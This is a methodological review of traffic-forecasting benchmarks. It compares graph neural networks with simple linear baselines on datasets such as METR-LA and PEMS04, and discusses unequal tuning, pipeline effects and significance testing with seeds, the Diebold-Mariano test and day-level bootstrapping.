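Some of this benchmark's METR-LA results were probably copied rather than re-run. Its table gives nine errors each for ARIMA and four other non-graph methods, and all 45 match the figures in the 2017 DCRNN paper. The NE-BJ results are more informative because there were no earlier results to copy. On that dataset, DGCRN's MAE was 5% lower than Graph WaveNet's at 15 minutes (3.56 against 3.74 km/h). At an hour, it was almost the same as that of GMAN, an attention model from 2020 (4.79 against 4.80).

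Liu and colleagues trained 11 neural networks on 2019 data from the larger LargeST road networks, in 15-minute steps. They used the settings recommended in each model's code and two random seeds. Graph WaveNet had the lowest average MAE on the San Diego subset, 17.74, just ahead of D²STGNN at 17.85. DSTAGNN, a model from 2022, scored 21.82, worse than DCRNN's 21.03. Liu and colleagues note that some earlier studies overlooked Graph WaveNet and AGCRN, and argue that future work should take them seriously.

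The ranking of the models also changed with the number of sensors. STGCN's error was 11% higher than Graph WaveNet's in San Diego, with 716 sensors, but 2% lower on the statewide dataset, with 8,600. STGCN also grew between the two datasets from about 500,000 parameters to 4.5 million, far more than Graph WaveNet's 469,000. A ranking from a few hundred sensors may not apply to a whole state, even when the same team runs every model.

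### Re-runs in 2026

A more recent paper, *Spectral Adaptive Graph Transformer for Efficient and Scalable Traffic Forecasting* (Ghaffari and colleagues), compares eight existing models with a new one called SAGT. Four of the eight are also in BasicTS, so their results from two independent re-runs can be compared. Each cell gives the MAE from BasicTS first, then the MAE from Ghaffari and colleagues.

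| Model | METR-LA | PEMS-BAY | PEMS04 | PEMS07 | PEMS08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGCRN | 3.16 / 3.19 | 1.60 / 1.62 | 19.28 / 19.40 | 20.68 / 20.66 | 15.78 / 15.86 |
| STGCN | 3.11 / 3.13 | 1.63 / 1.69 | 19.76 / 20.36 | 22.25 / 23.54 | 16.19 / 16.66 |
| StemGNN | 3.72 / 3.71 | 1.99 / 1.92 | 22.98 / 22.96 | 22.50 / 33.47 | 16.90 / 17.53 |
| DCRNN | 3.03 / 3.59 | 1.59 / 2.03 | 19.66 / 20.71 | 21.16 / 30.43 | 15.23 / 15.64 |

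The two teams' results differ by about 1% or less for AGCRN and by at most 6% for STGCN. DCRNN's error on PEMS07, however, is 44% higher in the newer study, a larger gap than the one between most rival models and more than seed variation can explain. On METR-LA, DCRNN has the lowest error of these four models in BasicTS but the third-lowest in the newer study. StemGNN's error on PEMS07 is high because training stalled and stopped early in two of three runs.

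The original DCRNN paper reported an MAE of 3.60 on METR-LA at an hour and lower errors at shorter horizons, so its average over all 12 steps must have been well below 3.60. This makes Shao and colleagues' average of 3.03 more credible than Ghaffari and colleagues' 3.59. Ghaffari and colleagues probably did not train DCRNN as well as its designers had. A shared pipeline makes errors comparable, but it does not guarantee that each model performs as well as it can.

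Researchers have also re-run published models in trajectory prediction, a neighbouring field that forecasts the paths of individual vehicles. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Ozone*, describe a platform for transport research and report trying to reproduce five published studies. Using the original code and data preparation, they came within 5% of the published figures for only two. Their results for the other three were off by 8% to 22%, which they attribute to undocumented differences in data preparation.

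Zheng and colleagues then retrained the same models in their own pipeline and report "agreement within 3 percent", without specifying which results they compared. If the new results matched the published ones, the pipeline recovered results that the original code could not. If repeated runs only matched each other, the pipeline is consistent, but the published figures may still be wrong. They do not name the five studies, and they caution that the result needs broader validation. Five studies of vehicle paths are also weak evidence about network-wide forecasts.

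### The road graph as part of the protocol

Even a shared pipeline contains choices that can affect the result, including how to turn a road network into a graph. STM-Graph, which Ghaffari and colleagues cite, kept the model the same and changed only how the raw data were mapped onto a graph. The choice of areas and resolution changed the errors by far more than the usual gap between competing models. Some of that effect may come from a change in the task, since larger areas contain more traffic and are likely to have larger absolute errors.

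The links between sensors can vary even when the sensors and the task stay the same. Liu and colleagues looked up road distances only between sensors within 4 kilometres of each other and dropped links with a weight below 0.01. Their statewide graph has about 23 links per sensor, compared with one or two in the four older flow datasets. They argue that graphs as sparse as the older ones severely limit what a model can learn from neighbouring roads. If so, models such as Graph WaveNet and AGCRN, which learn additional links from the data, have an advantage on the older datasets over models that rely entirely on the supplied graph. Li, Feng and colleagues used road distances for the two Californian datasets but straight-line distances for Beijing, where two segments can be close on the map but a long drive apart.

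Ghaffari and colleagues conclude that a comparison means little unless every model uses the same graph. Sharing a graph makes the comparison fair for that graph, but the models could rank differently on another.

### Keeping each designer's learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a model's parameters. Training overshoots good values if the rate is too high and may stop before reaching them if it is too low. The best rate differs between models, so a team that re-runs them has to decide whether to use the same rate for all of them.

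Ghaffari and colleagues kept each model's published rate, partly because a single rate would have made their own model look better than it should. Using published rates also prevents a benchmark team from picking rates that suit its favourite model.

The objection is that designers choose a learning rate to suit particular data and other settings, so a rate that works well with one training schedule may work badly with another. Ghaffari and colleagues trained all models on a common schedule, which cut the rate to a tenth after 25, 45 and 65 passes through the data. A mismatch between rate and schedule could be why DCRNN did so poorly in their study, although they did not test that explanation.

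Batch size, the number of windows a model processes before each update, raises the same difficulty. Ghaffari and colleagues used the published batch sizes unless a model ran out of memory. On the large Tokyo dataset, their 16-gigabyte graphics cards could hold only one window at a time for two of the attention models, STAEformer and TESTAM. Smaller batches make each update noisier, so a learning rate chosen for large batches may be too high. TESTAM still had the lowest MAE on that dataset, despite any handicap from the smaller batch.

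Other shared settings can also favour some models. BasicTS offers curriculum learning, in which a model first learns to forecast the next few minutes and then gradually longer horizons. Li, Feng and colleagues found that training DGCRN without it raised the model's one-hour MAE on METR-LA from 3.44 to 3.47. That increase of 0.03 is about a third of DGCRN's 0.09 lead over Graph WaveNet in their table. Using curriculum learning for every model removes this unfairness only if every model benefits from it equally.

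### Unequal tuning and authors' own models

Researchers can also tune every model afresh instead of using published settings, but the comparison is fair only if they tune each model equally. In the DGCRN benchmark, Li, Feng and colleagues adjusted their own model to each dataset but ran the baselines with their default settings. For instance, they described each sensor with 40 learned numbers on the Californian datasets and each road segment with 100 on NE-BJ, and found that the larger size clearly helped in Beijing. They measured such effects on the test set, so test results may have guided the choice. Ghaffari and colleagues avoided giving their own model this advantage by fixing its main size setting at the same value for all six datasets.

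Shao and colleagues' rule of tuning a model until it at least matches its published error protects against badly trained baselines. It would have flagged the DCRNN result on METR-LA in the newer study. But the rule does not help where no published error exists, and it is easy to meet where the published error was high. Published errors are also test errors, so checking against them probably meant looking at test results during tuning.

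A fairer method would give every model the same number of trial settings and choose between them on the validation set, but this can take a lot of computing time. On LargeST's Bay Area subset, a single training run took Liu and colleagues 15 hours for Graph WaveNet and 148 for D²STGNN. Ten trials each would take about six days for Graph WaveNet and two months for D²STGNN. Giving each model equal computing time would instead allow Graph WaveNet about ten trials for every one of D²STGNN's, which a supporter of the slower model could reasonably call unfair.

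Benchmark teams also tend to have designed some of the models they compare. Shao and colleagues designed D²STGNN, STEP and STID, which take the top three places on PEMS-BAY, PEMS04 and PEMS08. One of the three has the lowest MAE, or ties for it, on every dataset except PEMS03. This could happen without any bias in the code, because designers know which settings matter in their own model and are likely to build a pipeline around the training methods they already use.

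Results from other teams offer a partial check on whether BasicTS favoured D²STGNN. In BasicTS, D²STGNN beat Graph WaveNet by 5% on METR-LA. In the LargeST study, whose team designed neither model, D²STGNN's MAE was 1% lower than Graph WaveNet's in the Bay Area and slightly higher in San Diego. The advantage did not carry over, but this does not prove that BasicTS favoured D²STGNN, because the data and the length of the time steps were different. The LargeST team had a smaller stake of its own, since one member, Lei Bai, had co-designed AGCRN, which had the lowest MAE in Greater Los Angeles but not the lowest RMSE.

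A model's rank also depends on which models it is compared with. In Ghaffari and colleagues' comparison, their SAGT had the lowest MAE of any single model on PEMS08, 14.39, but did not rank first on any of the other five datasets. They left GC-MoE out of the ranking because it combines three separately trained networks, although it had a lower MAE than SAGT on five of the six datasets.

They also did not run D²STGNN, STEP or STID, whose errors on PEMS08 in BasicTS were between 14.00 and 14.21. Those figures come from another pipeline, but the two pipelines' errors for AGCRN on that dataset differ by only 0.5%. SAGT might well not have ranked first if these three models had been included.

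## Comparing complex models with simple baselines

The re-runs under one protocol mostly compared neural networks with each other. Such comparisons can show which network is most accurate, but not how much its complexity contributes to that accuracy. To measure that, researchers need to compare the networks with a simple method that makes good use of the same data. Several teams have done so since 2020, and their simple methods came much closer to the networks' accuracy than most published tables suggest.

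### A linear model of departures from the usual week

In 2022, Rodrigues reproduced the experiments of eight publications on nine datasets of road traffic and bike sharing. Travel follows a stable weekly pattern, and Rodrigues argued that much of the recent research ignored it. The study therefore added the same baseline to every comparison. It works in four steps:

1. Calculate each sensor's historical average for every time slot of the week, treating holidays as Sundays.
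2. Subtract the historical average from every reading, which leaves the departures from normal traffic.
3. Fit a linear regression that forecasts a departure from the previous ones, for example the last 12.
4. Add the historical average for the forecast time back to the result.

Suppose traffic on a road usually moves at 45 mph at 8:00 on a Tuesday and at 55 mph at 9:00. Today the speed at 8:00 is 35 mph, 10 mph below normal. If the regression predicts that 40% of that shortfall will remain after an hour, the forecast for 9:00 is 55 − 4 = 51 mph. The method takes seconds to compute and needs no tuning.

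On METR-LA, it compares with DCRNN as follows:

| Model | MAE: 15 min | 30 min | 60 min | RMSE: 15 min | 30 min | 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 4.19 | 4.19 | 4.19 | 7.84 | 7.84 | 7.84 |
| Linear model of departures | 3.28 | 3.68 | 4.02 | 5.71 | 6.60 | **7.32** |
| DCRNN | **2.77** | **3.15** | **3.60** | **5.38** | **6.45** | 7.59 |

For forecasts an hour ahead, DCRNN has the lower MAE (3.60 against 4.02) and the linear model has the lower RMSE (7.32 against 7.59), partly because the regression minimises squared errors. DCRNN's figures match those in its original paper, so the linear model's result is not due to a badly trained DCRNN. The linear model's RMSE at an hour is also slightly lower than the 7.37 that *Adaptive Graph Convolution Networks for Traffic Flow Forecasting* (2023) lists for Graph WaveNet. At 15 and 30 minutes, Graph WaveNet is clearly better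 than the linear model on both measures.

The linear model did best against T-GCN, a graph neural network, on taxi speeds in Shenzhen. Its MAE for forecasts an hour ahead was 3.55, compared with 4.67 for T-GCN. But the historical average also beat T-GCN, with an MAE of 4.63, and T-GCN's code had not reproduced its published results. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well neural networks can perform.

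On PEMS04, the neural model STG-NCDE was more accurate than the linear model, with an MAE of 19.21 against 20.03, a difference of 4%. The linear model still had a lower MAE than 16 of the 18 other methods in STG-NCDE's table, including DCRNN, STGCN and Graph WaveNet. That comparison used published scores, however, and all three of these networks had an MAE below 20.03 when Shao and colleagues re-ran them in BasicTS.

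At the longest horizon tested, an hour or so ahead, the linear model had a lower RMSE than the best reproduced model on seven of the nine datasets. Rodrigues gives MAEs for eight of the datasets, and the linear model had the lower MAE on four of them, once by only 0.002 bike trips.

### Forecasting a road from its own recent past

Two years earlier, Manibardo and colleagues had tested neural networks on a simpler task. They chose ten locations in each of four datasets: flow on streets in Madrid and on Californian freeways, and speed on streets in New York and on freeways in Seattle. Each model received a road's last five readings and forecast one to four steps ahead, which is up to an hour in Madrid and 20 minutes elsewhere.

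One study compared persistence with five simple learning methods (such as linear regression), five ensembles (which combine many small models) and five neural networks. Every method except persistence got 30 trials to find good settings, so none did worse for lack of tuning.

The neural networks did about as well as four of the five ensembles and only slightly better than the simpler methods. Persistence was so accurate one or two steps ahead that other methods had little room to improve on it. Manibardo and colleagues concluded that no method was clearly best and that there was no empirical reason to prefer neural networks for this task.

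R² may make the differences between models look smaller than they are. It equals 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always forecasting the average. Traffic varies so much over the day that most reasonable forecasts score close to 1. A rise of only 0.01, from 0.95 to 0.96, means an RMSE about 11% lower.

Manibardo and colleagues also deliberately chose a task that gave complex models little extra information to use. They wanted to show that complexity brings no advantage when every model already has the most useful information. None of their networks received readings from other roads, so the results do not apply to graph neural networks.

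### A neural network without a graph

STID, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *Spatial-Temporal Identity* (2022), provides more direct evidence about the graph. It is a neural network that never passes information between sensors. It learns one short list of numbers for each sensor, one for each time slot of the day and one for each day of the week. For METR-LA, that makes 207 + 288 + 7 = 502 lists. An ordinary network then forecasts a sensor's next hour from its last hour and the lists for that sensor, time slot and day.

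The lists help the network tell apart situations that look the same in the recent readings. A steady 60 mph will probably continue at 3:00 a.m., but at 3:30 p.m. it may come just before a queue.

In the BasicTS benchmark, STID, which forecasts each sensor without input from the others, performed about as well as Graph WaveNet, one of the best-known graph neural networks. Its MAE was 2% to 4% lower on four of the six older Californian datasets, but 3% higher on METR-LA and 5% higher on PEMS03. Shao and colleagues designed both STID and the benchmark, which may have helped STID.

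### Autoregression with a daily curve

Martin and colleagues returned to linear models in 2026 because they suspected that earlier teams had specified them badly. Their baseline, AR(12), forecasts a sensor's traffic as a weighted sum of its last 12 readings. They fitted a separate regression for each sensor and horizon, 2,484 in all for METR-LA. A second version adds sine and cosine terms that trace a smooth daily curve, so it uses the time of day, as the graph networks do, but not the day of the week.

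The table gives MAEs averaged over all 12 steps. The results for plain Graph WaveNet and D²STGNN come from BasicTS, and Martin and colleagues ran the other models themselves.

| Model | METR-LA | PEMS-BAY | PEMS03 | PEMS04 | PEMS07 | PEMS08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(12) | 4.10 | 2.25 | 21.60 | 27.79 | 31.54 | 22.42 |
| AR(12) with daily curve | 3.75 | 2.07 | 17.08 | 22.01 | 24.52 | 17.90 |
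| LSTM, a small recurrent network | 3.38 | 1.73 | 16.40 | 20.64 | 22.92 | 16.85 |
| Graph WaveNet | 3.03 | 1.59 | 14.59 | 18.80 | 20.44 | 14.67 |
| D²STGNN | **2.88** | **1.52** | 14.63 | **18.32** | **19.49** | 14.10 |
| Graph WaveNet combined with AR and daily curve | 3.06 | 1.60 | **14.38** | 18.46 | 20.21 | **13.95** |

The daily curve reduces the linear model's error by 8% to 9% for speeds and by 20% to 22% for flows. The better linear model's error is still 17% to 36% above that of the best graph network in the table. Graphs don't explain all of this gap, because the LSTM uses data from only one sensor at a time and also beats the linear model on every dataset.

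Martin and colleagues then combined the two approaches. The linear model makes a first forecast, and Graph WaveNet receives the linear model's recent errors and learns a correction:

combined forecast = linear forecast + learned correction

The idea is that the network no longer has to learn each sensor's routine and can concentrate on what the routine misses.

In the paper's results table, the combined Graph WaveNet has the lowest error only on PEMS03 and PEMS08. D²STGNN and STID both beat it on PEMS04 and PEMS07, and it is slightly worse than plain Graph WaveNet on the two speed datasets. These results do not support the paper's statement that the combined models are consistently better than the others on traffic data, including models that use the day of the week.

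The gain over plain Graph WaveNet is 5% on PEMS08 but less than 2% on the other three flow datasets. The table has no run of plain Graph WaveNet in Martin and colleagues' own code, so differences as small as 1% or 2% may come from the pipeline rather than from the linear model.

Their linear baseline is not the strongest available either. On PEMS04 its error is 22.01, while Rodrigues's linear model, which uses the day of the week, has an error of 20.03. The day matters a great deal there because five of the twelve test days fall on weekends or a holiday.

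### Adding yesterday and last week

In *From GPU to Microcontroller*, Purini, Narwadkar and Gangadharan (2026) gave a linear model this weekly information in another way. To forecast 9:00 on a Tuesday, the model uses the sensor's last 12 readings, the 12 readings up to 9:00 on Monday, and the 12 up to 9:00 on the previous Tuesday. Without the readings from the day before and the week before, its MAPE on PEMS03 rises from 15.5% to 20.1%. The model has 444 parameters per sensor, and a slightly smaller version trains in 7.4 seconds on a microcontroller.

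Purini and colleagues' method had an MAE of 18.00 on PEMS03, 21.04 on PEMS04, 21.99 on PEMS07 and 15.22 on PEMS08. These errors are 23%, 12%, 8% and 4% higher than those of Graph WaveNet in BasicTS. The method looks much better in their own paper, partly because they copied the rival models' scores from another paper. On PEMS07, for example, they list an MAE of 26.39 for Graph WaveNet, while the BasicTS re-run gave 20.44.

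Another version keeps learning during the test, adjusting its weights in proportion to its latest error whenever a new reading arrives. This lowered the MAE on PEMS08 to 14.63, just below Graph WaveNet's 14.67. The procedure relies only on past readings, so a road authority could use it in practice. But the parameters of the neural networks in the comparison stayed fixed during the test, and those networks might also improve if they kept learning.

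The model's RMSEs look remarkably good but call for some caution. On PEMS04, its RMSE is 43% higher than its MAE, compared with 63% for Rodrigues's linear model, which also minimises squared errors. Purini and colleagues may have calculated an RMSE for each sensor and averaged the results, which usually gives a lower number than calculating one RMSE from all the errors.

### Weak baselines under familiar names

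ARIMA is a family of models, and three numbers specify each member. They give the number of past readings it uses, the number of times it replaces the series with the changes between readings, and the number of past errors it uses. The weak "ARIMA" baselines that Rodrigues found were ARIMA(1,0,0), whose forecast h steps ahead is

mean + φ^h × (latest reading − mean)

where φ is fitted to the data and is usually a little below 1.

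Suppose the mean speed is 60 mph, φ is 0.95 and a queue has reduced the speed to 30 mph. The forecast for an hour ahead, or 12 steps, is 60 − 0.95¹² × 30, or about 44 mph. The model gives the same forecast at 7:30, when the queue will probably grow, as at 9:30, when it will probably clear, so beating it shows very little about a neural network.

The term "historical average" is just as ambiguous. Rodrigues found it used for the mean of the last few readings, which lags behind whenever traffic is rising or falling. *PGCN* (2022) uses it for the latest reading alone, which is persistence. *DL-Traff* (2021) avoids the confusion by testing both methods under separate names, HistoricalAverage and CopyLastSteps.

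The published figures for PEMS04 suggest a case of this kind. Rodrigues calculated an MAE of 26.26 for the historical average, but *Multi-Scale Spatial-Temporal Recurrent Networks for Traffic Flow Prediction* (2023) lists 38.03. At least one similar figure almost certainly comes from recent readings. In *A novel hybrid time-varying graph neural network for traffic flow forecasting* (2024), the error of the "historical average" averages 38.56 and rises from 30.70 at 15 minutes to 50.84 at an hour. The paper describes the method as a seasonal average, but a real historical average would have the same error at every horizon.

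The origin of 38.03 is less certain. The 2023 paper describes the method only as an average of historical flows. *Adaptive Graph Convolutional Recurrent Network for Traffic Forecasting* (Bai, Yao and colleagues, 2020) defines its historical average as the mean for the same time slot on previous days. If that mean combined weekdays and weekends, it would produce large errors on the five days off in the test period. An average error of about 55 vehicles on those days would raise the overall MAE from 26 to 38, and an error of that size is plausible. So 38.03 may come from a mean of recent readings or from an average that ignores the day of the week. Either way, the baseline is weaker than the one Rodrigues used.

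The same paper also contains a probable copying error. Its RMSE and MAPE for the historical average are 59.24 and 27.88% on both PEMS04 and PEMS08, although the MAEs differ.

The choice of baseline greatly affects how impressive a neural network looks. These are MAEs on PEMS04:

| Method | Information used | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| "Historical average" in the 2023 paper | Uncertain | 38.03 |
| "ARIMA" in STG-NCDE's paper | Uncertain | 33.73 |
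| AR(12), Martin and colleagues | Last hour | 27.79 |
| Historical average, Rodrigues | Time of day, day of the week | 26.26 |
| AR(12) with daily curve, Martin and colleagues | Last hour, time of day | 22.01 |
| Linear model, Purini and colleagues | Last hour, yesterday, last week | 21.04 |
| Linear model of departures, Rodrigues | Last hour, time of day, day of the week | 20.03 |
| Graph WaveNet, BasicTS | Last hour at all sensors, time of day | 18.80 |
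| STID, BasicTS | Last hour, time of day, day of the week | 18.35 |
| D²STGNN, BasicTS | Last hour at all sensors, time of day, day of the week | 18.32 |

Graph WaveNet's error is 51% lower than that of the weakest simple method but only 6% lower than that of the strongest. The results come from several pipelines, so small differences mean little, but the simple methods' errors vary far too widely to be explained by differences between pipelines.

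Weak baselines can also lead to wrong conclusions about why a model works. *Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting* notes that DCRNN and STGCN beat the historical average, ARIMA and an LSTM, and concludes that graph convolution captures the structure of the road network. But DCRNN and STGCN differ from these baselines in much more than the graph. To isolate the graph's effect, researchers need to compare a graph network with an equally capable network that has no graph.

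Some new work still lacks strong simple baselines. In *SIMBAD*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) built a graph network that also receives readings from earlier days and weeks, and relies on them less when current traffic looks unusual. They report errors 4.12% lower on average than those of the best competing model. All 11 models in their main comparison are neural networks, so it doesn't show how close a linear model with the same weekly data would have come to that accuracy.

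### How much the graph contributes

On PEMS04, replacing Rodrigues's linear model with STID lowers the error by 8%, and moving from STID to D²STGNN lowers it by another 0.2%. A neural network therefore seems useful on this dataset, but readings from other sensors add almost nothing to average accuracy. On METR-LA, by contrast, D²STGNN's error is 8% lower than STID's, although other differences between the two models may explain part of that.

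*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* points out that the most effective methods learn their own graph from the data instead of using the road map, and argues that this casts doubt on how much spatial structure contributes. It notes that such forecasting systems clearly work in practice, but criticizes a benchmark culture that has sometimes rewarded elaborate designs over honest comparison with strong baselines.

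Defenders of graph networks can reply that an average over all horizons doesn't show at which horizons data from neighbouring roads helps most. Rodrigues, too, warns against neglecting these roads, especially at short horizons. On METR-LA, DCRNN's MAE is 16% lower than the linear model's at 15 minutes, but only 10% lower at an hour. Rodrigues also argues that tests should concentrate on incidents, special events and extreme weather, when the weekly pattern is least useful.

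A graph network may also do badly because of its design, even when neighbouring points contain useful information. Martin and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which each point depended on its own past and on its neighbours. Since they had generated the data, they could calculate how much a perfect model would gain from the graph. On their scale, 0 means no gain over ARIMA and 100 means the full possible gain.

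In tests that varied how long a neighbour's influence took to arrive, T-GCN averaged −133, far worse than ARIMA. T-GCN blends each point's own reading with those of its neighbours before processing them. A modified version that processed the two separately averaged 84. The data were much simpler than real traffic, but similar delays occur on roads, where a queue takes time to reach the next sensor.

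The best evidence for graph networks comes from city streets. *Metropolis-Scale Road Network Datasets for Fine-Grained Urban Traffic Modeling* (Velikonivtsev, Alimaskina and colleagues, 2025) provides data from two cities, with 53,530 and 94,009 road segments. Speeds and volumes for individual segments come from drivers' GPS signals, and the graph records which segments a driver can legally move between. The older datasets have only scattered freeway sensors. The team found that delays on nearby segments were more closely related when distance was measured along the roads instead of in a straight line.

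They compared a linear model with five graph networks, giving each trainable model 12 hours of training. One network ran out of memory on the larger city. In 17 of the 18 remaining comparisons, the graph network had a lower MAE than the linear model. The team's own SVR-GNN, which compresses a segment's inputs into one list of numbers and averages the lists of neighbouring segments, performed best. Its errors were about 17% to 22% lower than the linear model's. It took 2.9 minutes to produce the test forecasts for the smaller city, compared with 1.3 minutes for the linear model and 123 for DCRNN.

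Velikonivtsev and colleagues conclude that information about the road network is important for accurate forecasts. Their experiment makes this likely but does not prove it, because they did not test a neural network without a graph. Some of the gain over the linear model could come from learning nonlinear patterns, as it does for STID on PEMS04. Running SVR-GNN without the step that averages neighbouring segments would separate the two effects.

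## Whether a difference in error is larger than chance

Many of the leads in published comparisons are between 1% and 5%. Chance can produce a lead of that size in at least four ways.

| Source of luck | What could have turned out differently | How researchers can measure it or allow for it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | The random starting weights and the order of the training data | Train each model several times |
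| Test period | The days in the test set | Diebold-Mariano test, or resampling of whole days |
| Datasets | The roads and cities in the comparison | More datasets, and tests that use ranks |
| Number of models tried | How many rivals competed for the lowest error | Stricter thresholds, or data that nobody has used before |

A method that measures one source of chance variation usually ignores the others. A difference in error can therefore appear reliable after accounting for unusual days and still be due to the random seed used in training.

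### Seeds

Ghaffari and colleagues trained each model with three seeds. The standard deviation of the MAE across runs was below 0.2 for most combinations of model and dataset, but a few models varied far more.

| Model and dataset | Mean MAE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| TESTAM, PEMS04 | 18.73 | 0.03 |
| PDFormer, PEMS04 | 18.23 | 0.06 |
| SAGT, PEMS08 | 14.39 | 0.11 |
| TESTAM, PEMS08 | 14.64 | 0.15 |
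| PDFormer, PEMS08 | 15.27 | 0.82 |
| MegaCRN, PEMS07 | 28.00 | 4.05 |
| StemGNN, PEMS07 | 33.47 | 7.32 |

StemGNN's mean error is probably not close to the error of any single run. If the two runs in which training stalled had the same error, the figures imply an MAE of about 38 for each and 25 for the third.

Ghaffari and colleagues advise readers to treat differences smaller than the standard deviations as ties. With only three runs, that rule is lenient. A stricter comparison divides the difference between two means by its standard error, √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations and n is the number of runs. PDFormer's lead over TESTAM on PEMS04 is about 13 standard errors, so variation between random seeds cannot explain it. SAGT's lead over TESTAM on PEMS08 is 0.25, which is larger than either standard deviation but only 2.3 standard errors. With three runs each,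 a difference must reach about 2.9 standard errors to pass the usual 5% threshold, so SAGT's only first place could be due to variation between seeds.

Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the results follow a normal distribution, a measured value of 0.15 is compatible with a true value from 0.08 to 0.94. Ten runs would narrow that range to between 0.10 and 0.27.

Repeating a run with the same seed doesn't show how much a model's error depends on the choice of seed. Ghaffari and colleagues used the same seed to repeat their training of SAGT and got the same training and validation losses to four decimal places, which is a good check on their records only.

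### Judging noise from a single run

Li, Chen and Jin (2026), in *Explaining spatial information flow in short-term traffic forecasting models*, used only one seed, so they had to gauge the noise in another way. They forecast traffic half an hour ahead at 498 detectors on England's main roads, using data from 2019. Their network has one graph attention layer in the encoder, which processes past readings, and another in the decoder, which produces the forecast. In each layer, the network uses readings from a detector's neighbours. The team removed one or both of these layers and retrained the network.

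| Version | MAE for flow (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|
| Both graph layers | 124.3 |
| Without the encoder's graph layer | 118.3 |
| Without the decoder's graph layer | 117.8 |
| Without either | 127.8 |

The validation error was still fluctuating when training ended. In one run, its last five values were 124.5, 123.8, 143.9, 124.8 and 129.3. Across six runs, the standard deviation of the last five values ranged from 4.0 to 8.5, with a median of 4.2. Li, Chen and Jin therefore consider any difference below about 4 vehicles per hour impossible to interpret from a single run. They draw no conclusion about which layer matters more, because the error after removing one layer differed by only 0.55 from the error after removing the other.

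The team treat the improvements of 6.0 and 6.6 from removing a layer as meaningful, which may be too generous. If the final error of each run has a standard deviation of 4.2, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 4.2, or 5.9, so a gap of 6 would not be unusual by chance. They acknowledge that new seeds could add more variation than they measured. When they changed the formula that controls how much each sensor takes from its neighbours, the network with both layers instead did better than the networks with one.

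### Why a million forecasts are not a million trials

The METR-LA test set contains about 6,850 windows for 207 sensors, or 1.4 million forecasts at each horizon. The errors in these forecasts are not independent, because a single event, such as a crash that blocks a freeway, can cause large errors at many sensors and in many successive windows. A tiny difference between two models may therefore be due to chance, even though it would be conclusive with 1.4 million independent trials.

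If the errors at any two of n sensors have an average correlation of ρ, the sensors are worth only this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A set of 207 sensors with an average correlation of 0.1 is equivalent to 9.6 independent sensors. More sensors would barely help, since even the 8,600 in LargeST would be equivalent to only 10 if the average correlation stayed the same.

A similar formula applies to time. If each error has a correlation of φ with the next, and the correlation fades steadily as the gap grows, n successive errors carry as much information as n(1 − φ) ÷ (1 + φ) independent ones. With φ at 0.95, METR-LA's 6,850 windows are equivalent to about 176 independent ones. Together, the two illustrative correlations make 1.4 million forecasts equivalent to about 1,700 independent ones. Treating every forecast as independent would give a standard error 29 times too small.

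The English study provides a more direct measurement. Over its 73 test days, the daily error for flow averaged 124.5 vehicles per hour, with a standard deviation of 17.4 between days. If the days were independent, the 95% interval for the average would be about 4 vehicles per hour, or 3%, either side. PEMS04 has only 12 test days, and if its daily errors varied as much, the interval would be about 9% either side.

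A day with many crashes is hard for both models to forecast, so an estimate of the difference between their errors is more precise than an estimate of either error alone. Researchers should therefore calculate this difference for each day or time step and study how it varies.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

Economists have had a standard test for such differences since 1995. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe the Diebold-Mariano test as essentially a robust t-statistic, which is an average divided by a standard error that allows for correlation. They attribute its immediate success partly to its simplicity and partly to the wide range of error measures with which it works. Triacca, in *Lesson19*, a set of lecture slides, starts from the actual values and two series of forecasts. For traffic, the calculation could go as follows:

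1. At each time t, subtract model B's absolute error from model A's to get d(t). For a road network, average the absolute errors over all sensors first, so that correlated sensors do not count as separate observations.
2. Calculate the average difference, d̄, over all T times.
3. Calculate γ₀, the variance of the differences, and γₖ, the covariance between differences k steps apart.
4. For forecasts h steps ahead, calculate

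DM = d̄ ÷ √[(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … + 2γₕ₋₁) ÷ T]

If the two sets of forecasts are equally accurate, DM falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. The covariances are included up to lag h − 1 because two forecasts made fewer than h steps apart can both miss the same unforeseen event.

Suppose that two models forecast the speed on a road ten minutes ahead, which is two steps, at ten successive times. The differences in absolute error, in miles per hour, are 2, 2, 1, 1, −1, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Model B is better by 1 mph on average. The variance γ₀ is 1.6 and the covariance γ₁ is 0.9, so

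DM = 1 ÷ √[(1.6 + 1.8) ÷ 10] = 1.71

This is inside the range, so B's lead could be due to chance. Leaving out the covariance would give 1 ÷ √(1.6 ÷ 10) = 2.5, and B would wrongly appear significantly better.

Ten observations are too few for a real test. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) showed in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that the estimated variance is often negative when forecasts look several steps ahead and the sample is small. If γ₁ were −0.9 in the example, the sum in brackets would be −0.2, which has no square root. An hour-ahead traffic forecast needs 11 covariances, so the problem could arise if a team tested only a few hours.

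Correlation can also last longer than the formula allows, for example when a queue persists for three hours or roadworks make a whole week unusual. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy under Long Memory* (Kruse, Leschinski and Will, 2016) extended the test to series whose correlations fade very slowly, and applied it to financial volatility.

In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold, one of the test's inventors, objects that researchers use it to compare models, when it was meant for comparing forecasts. He recommends comparing models with simpler methods that use the full sample. Those methods are hard to apply to neural networks with hundreds of thousands of parameters, so traffic researchers will probably keep using held-out data. The distinction still matters to them, because the test compares two finished sets of forecasts and doesn't account for the possibility that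 another random seed would have produced different ones.

### Resampling whole days

Li, Chen and Jin used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the data. They drew 73 days at random from their 73 test days, so that some days appeared several times and others not at all, and calculated the difference between two models' errors over the drawn days. They repeated the draw and the calculation 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing whole days preserves the correlation within each day, so they did not have to estimate it.

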